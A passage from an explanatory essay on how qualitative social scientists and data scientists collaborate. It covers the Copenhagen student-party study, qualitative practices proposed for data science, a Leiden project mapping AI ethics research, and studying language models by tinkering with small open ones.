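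A lack of coding skills helps explain why the scientometrics expert ended up operating the software. It explains less about what the teams achieved, since people with little experience of such tools produced the responsibility score, though Moats helped by suggesting sentiment analysis. Better skills might not make critics more enthusiastic about quantitative methods. One participant in the rankings workshop observed that the qualitative researchers had been more optimistic about these methods than the people who knew them well.

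The rankings team provides the best evidence that people divide work out of habit, since its members returned to familiar jobs at an event whose organisers wanted to prevent that. But they had only three days and had to present something at the end. Participants said that time constraints and the technical possibilities had narrowed their plans. A longer project would better test how much of this was habit.

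The workshops were least able to test whether unequal power causes the misunderstanding. A social scientist was in charge and most participants were qualitative researchers, yet the rankings team still split up, so disciplines can separate even when technical experts do not dominate. In the Social Science Space interview, however, Seaver said that the tech community has more power than he does to push its definitions, even of "culture" and "taste". Nobody at the workshops had comparable power over the other participants.

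## What happened when researchers tried to work across the divide?

Moats and Seaver wanted further studies to find out what the tensions between the two fields "turn on", without hiding the tensions or taking them as given. Statisticians and interviewers on the same team may never discover where they disagree if they work separately. If they expect numbers and interpretation to clash, they may also blame that for quarrels that have another cause.

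### Two records of one party

Blok and Pedersen (2014), in *Complementary Social Science?*, applied the physicist Niels Bohr's principle of complementarity to ethnography and large digital datasets. Bohr had described the principle to anthropologists in a 1938 talk. Two ways of observing something are complementary if they exclude each other and their results can't be combined into one picture, but a full account needs both. Blok and Pedersen also objected to critics who only debunk big data from outside, watching computational researchers as if they were an exotic tribe. They preferred to work inside a large data project and build their own questions into it.

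The Copenhagen Social Networks Study included physicists, computer scientists and economists. It gave smartphones to first-year students at the Technical University of Denmark and collected data about their calls, messages and locations. The phones also used Bluetooth to detect which other phones were nearby. Mette My Madsen, an anthropologist, enrolled as a student in 2013, took part in teaching and social events for a year, and carried one of the phones.

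For *Stitching together the heterogenous party*, Blok, Carlsen and colleagues (2017) spent a week comparing the Bluetooth record of a single student party with field notes. According to University Post's *Researchers in search of the good party*, the phones could show how many people came, where they stood, and when small groups formed and broke up. Madsen could not have followed all 200 guests this way, but her field notes described people dancing on the sofas and two guests in fleece animal costumes. They also recorded the mood, which the phones could not.

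Before the team could compare anything, it had to establish where the party was and who took part. Madsen recalls in *Data as Monads* that these questions seemed trivial at first, but they led to problems with competing mathematical models, the interpretation of calculations and research ethics, and every step changed the data slightly. If a student crossed the room to fetch a coat, for example, the phone might register the people nearby, but somebody would have to decide whether that student was a guest. Madsen concludes that such decisions are part of the data. If she is right, the Bluetooth record already contained interpretation, and the two records were less separate than the word "complementarity" implies.

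Moats's worry that complementarity keeps the disciplines apart therefore applies better to an ordinary division of labour than to what Blok and Pedersen wanted. However, the party team consisted of anthropologists and sociologists, so its work is better evidence that two kinds of data can be combined than that two professions can work together. Blok later noted that the collaborators in the wider project all spoke of "experiments" but used the word in different and partly incompatible ways.

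The result of the party study was also more a way of working than a finding about parties. Pedersen told University Post that the team had made progress towards measuring social atmosphere but had not found the formula for a good party.

### Qualitative methods for data scientists

In *Why the Data Revolution Needs Qualitative Thinking* (2021), Tanweer, Gade and colleagues cite Moats and Seaver among those who want data scientists to learn new skills and collaborate with social scientists. They propose that data scientists who study society adopt interpretivism, abductive reasoning and reflexivity. Their main example is a project on Northern Ireland by two of them and other researchers. Britain authorised internment without trial there in 1971, and the researchers wanted to know how officials justified this policy to one another. They labelled passages in prime ministers' security correspondence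 from 1969 to 1973, intending to train a language model to label the rest.

Interpretivism means asking what an action or a document meant to the people involved. The researchers spent about three months studying the conflict, and learned that the government of Northern Ireland had banned public marches when it introduced internment. The ban would mostly affect Protestants and was meant to keep Catholics from feeling singled out, so the researchers counted it as part of the effort to justify internment. Someone who did not know the history could easily have labelled it irrelevant.

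Abductive reasoning means starting with an assumption and forming a new explanation when the evidence does not fit. The researchers began with one category for all the government's strategic motives. After labelling a small set of documents, they saw that it combined two conflicting attitudes. Officials felt political pressure to introduce internment, but some doubted its military value. The researchers split the category before doing most of the labelling. Otherwise the model would have learned to treat the pressure and the doubts as the same.

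Reflexivity means examining how one's methods, position and assumptions shape one's findings. After each session, the researchers wrote notes about unclear rules, disagreements and their own reactions to the documents. Reflexivity can also lead someone to question a whole project. Tanweer and colleagues imagine a contest to predict where crime will occur, and a data scientist who has assumed the police need to be more efficient. After questioning that assumption, the data scientist might decide not to take part.

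They believe these practices gave the Northern Ireland project more accurate labels, but they do not compare its results with those of a model trained without them. Two Wikipedia studies provide better evidence, at least for interpretivism. The first counted every time an automated editing program, or bot, undid another bot's edit as a conflict, and found a great deal of conflict. Stuart Geiger and Aaron Halfaker then looked at why bots undid each other's edits, and found that only about 1% of the reversals could count as conflict. In the rest, one bot might, for example, flag an article that had no links to other pages, and another would remove the flag once somebody added a link.

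The proposal has drawbacks. Another team would find it hard to repeat months of discussion about labels, and data scientists value reproducible results. Tanweer and colleagues acknowledge this problem and leave researchers to weigh it in each project. They also ask much more of data scientists than of their critics, whereas Moats and Seaver questioned the assumptions of both groups. The University of Washington's eScience Institute supported the Northern Ireland research, and it is unclear how well the approach would work at a company with a product to ship.

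### Mapping AI ethics research

Moats and Seaver took the idea that disagreements can improve a research problem from the philosopher Patrice Maniglier. He argues that researchers partly create problems rather than just finding them, often by noticing how differently people in two disciplines see the same thing.

The team borrowed Helen Verran's term "disconcertment" to help recognise such moments. It describes the feeling that something is wrong or unsettling when different ways of knowing meet. A researcher might feel it when a colleague questions a word that had seemed too obvious to define. Because a dispute can harm some people more than others, the team also thought that people should provoke these moments with care, looking after working relationships and considering how a dispute will affect each person.

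Their own project began in spring 2020, when Moats received a small grant to visit Ludo Waltman and Nees Jan van Eck, scientometrics specialists at Leiden University. They decided to map research on AI ethics, and the anthropologist Tjitske Holtrop soon joined them. Judit Varga, an STS scholar, and Dechesne came later. For most of them it was an informal, part-time project without deadlines, which let them swap roles. Qualitative researchers helped design the database searches, and computer scientists analysed texts by hand.

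Their first disagreement was about "interdisciplinarity". Moats suggested that the problems with AI might come down to who gets included in collaborations, and that publication data might reveal this. His colleagues pointed out that computer scientists might write about ethics without consulting a philosopher, and social scientists might criticise AI without meeting a computer scientist. Moats realised that he had been thinking only of direct collaboration, which is what STS researchers usually observe. The team then asked what forms interdisciplinarity took, instead of trying to detect it.

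To decide which papers belonged to the field, they then searched the Microsoft Academic database for papers from 2000 to 2019 with "artificial intelligence" and a word beginning with "ethic" in the title or abstract. They found 1,287, surprisingly few for such a fashionable subject.

Waltman proposed grouping papers by their citations and looking for groups in which the two terms were common. This would include papers that never used the terms but cited, or were cited by, papers that did. One promising group contained 1,743 papers. Moats read some of them and found broad statements of principle and citations across disciplines, but little sign of direct collaboration. He wanted a search that would include such collaboration if it existed.

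The team finally chose a scoring system, which some members had resisted because the scores would be arbitrary. They gave each of 18 ethics terms and 16 AI terms a score from 1 to 5, with advice from the ethicist Jeroen van den Hoven. A paper needed at least 5 points from each list to qualify. For example, an abstract containing "machine learning" (4), "big data" (3), "fair" (4) and "bias" (2) would score 7 for AI and 6 for ethics, so it would qualify without mentioning either "artificial intelligence" or "ethics".

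This search found 5,455 papers, including more research on specific uses of AI. It also found many that hardly discussed ethics, including some that used the word only for the approval researchers need before studying people. The scores could cause other false matches. "Risk" (3), "safety" (1) and "security" (1) add up to 5, so a purely technical paper on accident prevention might qualify.

The members never agreed on how best to define the field, but they had noticed that each search favoured certain people, and that searching for a popular label might favour those who were good at promoting themselves. They began to ask how to map the field in a way that respected different disciplines' ideas of it.

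The next dispute began in a video meeting, when Moats admitted that he had not managed to make a map that "works". Waltman asked what he meant. Moats later explained that his maps looked too uniform and he wanted distinct clusters that might reflect tensions between approaches. Waltman joked that Moats seemed to be looking for controversy, and Holtrop asked whether that meant Waltman was looking for harmony.

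Moats had previously mapped arguments on social media, and he realised that he had expected academic papers to behave the same way. He also wanted maps to help him choose which of the underlying texts to read, while Waltman and van Eck wanted to discover large patterns. Holtrop could not tell the different types of map apart by looking at them, and would not normally have attended such a technical meeting. A question she asked helped the others see that they had been judging the maps by different standards.

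Van Eck took the data and returned a few days later with a new map of the 1,000 most relevant publications. It linked two papers if one cited the other, if they cited the same work, or if the same later papers cited both. The map showed fairly clear divisions between disciplines. It showed more division than Moats's maps had, even though Holtrop had teased Van Eck's side about harmony.

One of Moats's maps had linked articles to keywords in their abstracts. This may explain part of the difference, since researchers in separate disciplines can use the same words without citing each other. Many AI ethics researchers confirmed in interviews that discussions often stayed within disciplines, but the team did not claim that either map was the true one and decided to use them mainly to start conversations.

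The researchers tried to work across the divide with two focus groups of five to seven people, one on criminal justice and the other on radiology. The participants included computer scientists, philosophers, sociologists, anthropologists, a criminologist and a doctor. Moats asked what they recognised in the maps and what was missing. The participants mostly criticised the maps. Some could not find their own discipline, and others missed work they considered essential. One wanted a cluster on sustainability.

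The team was disappointed until it listened to the recordings again. One participant described asking colleagues to define certain terms. A social scientist had replied that they should leave the terms open so that everyone could connect with them, and the participant felt that this ended the discussion. Another participant, also a social scientist, was "a little annoyed" by this story and argued that finding out where a term is unclear is part of the work. They disagreed about whether a discussion should begin with definitions. The team had set out to describe AI ethics, but now it wanted to provoke disagreement within the field and to learn how maps could prompt useful conversations like this one.

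### Did the disagreements improve the project?

The search for papers is the clearest support for the team's claim. Because the members had different ideas of the field, they assembled a larger and more varied collection, and another researcher could check whether it was an improvement. The collection was also less precise, so whether it was better depends on what someone wanted to use it for.

The other evidence relies more on the team's judgement of its own work. When the project ended, each member listed its turning points and what had caused them. They did this to test Maniglier's idea, so they had reason to look for moments of tension, and they found one behind every turning point. Moats and colleagues do not examine disagreements that produced nothing useful, or compare their project with one whose members agreed on definitions first.

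A new question is also not necessarily better. Moats had been disrupting the usual roles of disciplines since his 2017 workshops, and the Leiden project ended up with a similar aim. A funder who had paid for a reliable map of AI ethics might say that the project had drifted from its purpose. The old division of labour did not disappear completely either, since van Eck, a specialist, took the data away and solved the problem with the map.

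The focus groups are a harder test because the participants had not spent months getting to know the team. Moats and colleagues concede that the maps made them reflect deeply but mostly brought out disagreements in the focus groups. They suggest this was because the team had more time, more flexible identities or a greater stake in making the maps work. The team could also change a map it disliked, while the participants saw finished images that hid the arguments behind them. As for care, the team hoped that participants felt comfortable disagreeing, but gives no evidence from the participants that they did.

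Dechesne, who gave a kinder verdict on her focus group, later joined the team. The organisers had also invited people who had written important papers, but many declined or never replied, so those who came were probably more interested than most in talking to other disciplines.

Moats and colleagues say that a team needs enough in common to have a conversation and enough variety to raise difficult questions. This is sensible advice, but their claim is hard to disprove, because one could always say that the members of a failed collaboration had been too different, too similar or not careful enough. The claim would be easier to test if somebody specified the right amount of difference before a project began.

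*Making problems* does not cite the 2019 article, although Moats co-wrote both. In 2019 the organisers set the task, but in Leiden the scientometrics specialists helped choose the question and could change the tools. The focus group participants were more like the 2019 participants because they also had to respond to something others had designed. The difference between the team and the focus groups suggests that helping with the design may matter as much as the tool.

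The Leiden project also partly shows what the tensions are about. The argument about the maps was mainly between Moats and Waltman, who disagreed about what a map is for. Both make maps with software, so a simple contrast between qualitative and quantitative research would not explain their disagreement. A team that had taken the usual divide for granted could have missed that they disagreed about the purpose of maps.

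### When a model is too large to take apart

Anyone with an ordinary computer can run a topic model, change a setting and see what happens. Large language models, the systems behind AI chatbots, are much harder to study this way. Zhang, Shen and colleagues (2025) point out in *Tinkering Against Scaling* that most university teams cannot afford to train one. They estimate that even the "small" models in Microsoft's Phi series would cost at least $4 million each to train.

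This affects researchers on both sides of the divide. Those who use a company's model to analyse society know little about how the company trained it, and may be unable to repeat their study after the company retires the model. Critics may come to treat the model as a black box and attribute enormous power to it without showing how it produces any particular effect. Companies can offer critics access, but Zhang and colleagues warn that companies favour certain kinds of project and that individual researchers have little bargaining power.

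In *Field Theory*, Nelson (2026) reaches a similar conclusion. She writes that when companies control the most powerful systems, academics become "users rather than architects of their own methods". A company can change a model without warning, raise its price or withdraw access. Nelson sees a strong case for social scientists to refuse such models entirely and use open ones. She also wants openness about training data and governance, which is a stricter standard than letting people download a model.

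Zhang and colleagues recommend "tinkering", or learning about AI by modifying small models and testing larger ones that are openly available. In one experiment they describe, Li had three sizes of Llama 3.1, an older family of Meta models, sort scientific papers by whether they offered an interesting hypothesis, a technical advance or a new finding. Li then changed the order of the options, rearranged the prompt or reversed the question, as survey researchers do to catch careless answers. Under some of these changes, the smaller models gave a different answer up to 25.4% of the time, and even the largest was not fully consistent. Newer models may do better, but a critic can test them in the same way without knowing how to build a model.

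Tinkering can also help ethnographers decide what to study. Anders Munk and colleagues trained a model to predict which emoji people would use on Facebook pages. They suggested that ethnographers study the cases it got wrong, because these were more likely to be ambiguous. The errors are useful to both fields, since data scientists can try to reduce them while ethnographers ask what the model missed.

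But a small model is only a rough substitute for the systems that companies run. Zhang and colleagues accept this, and suggest using small models as simplified examples to compare with real systems. Critics would still have to study the people who build and adjust those systems. For example, tinkering with a playlist algorithm at home would not have revealed that Brad's whole company listened to the results.
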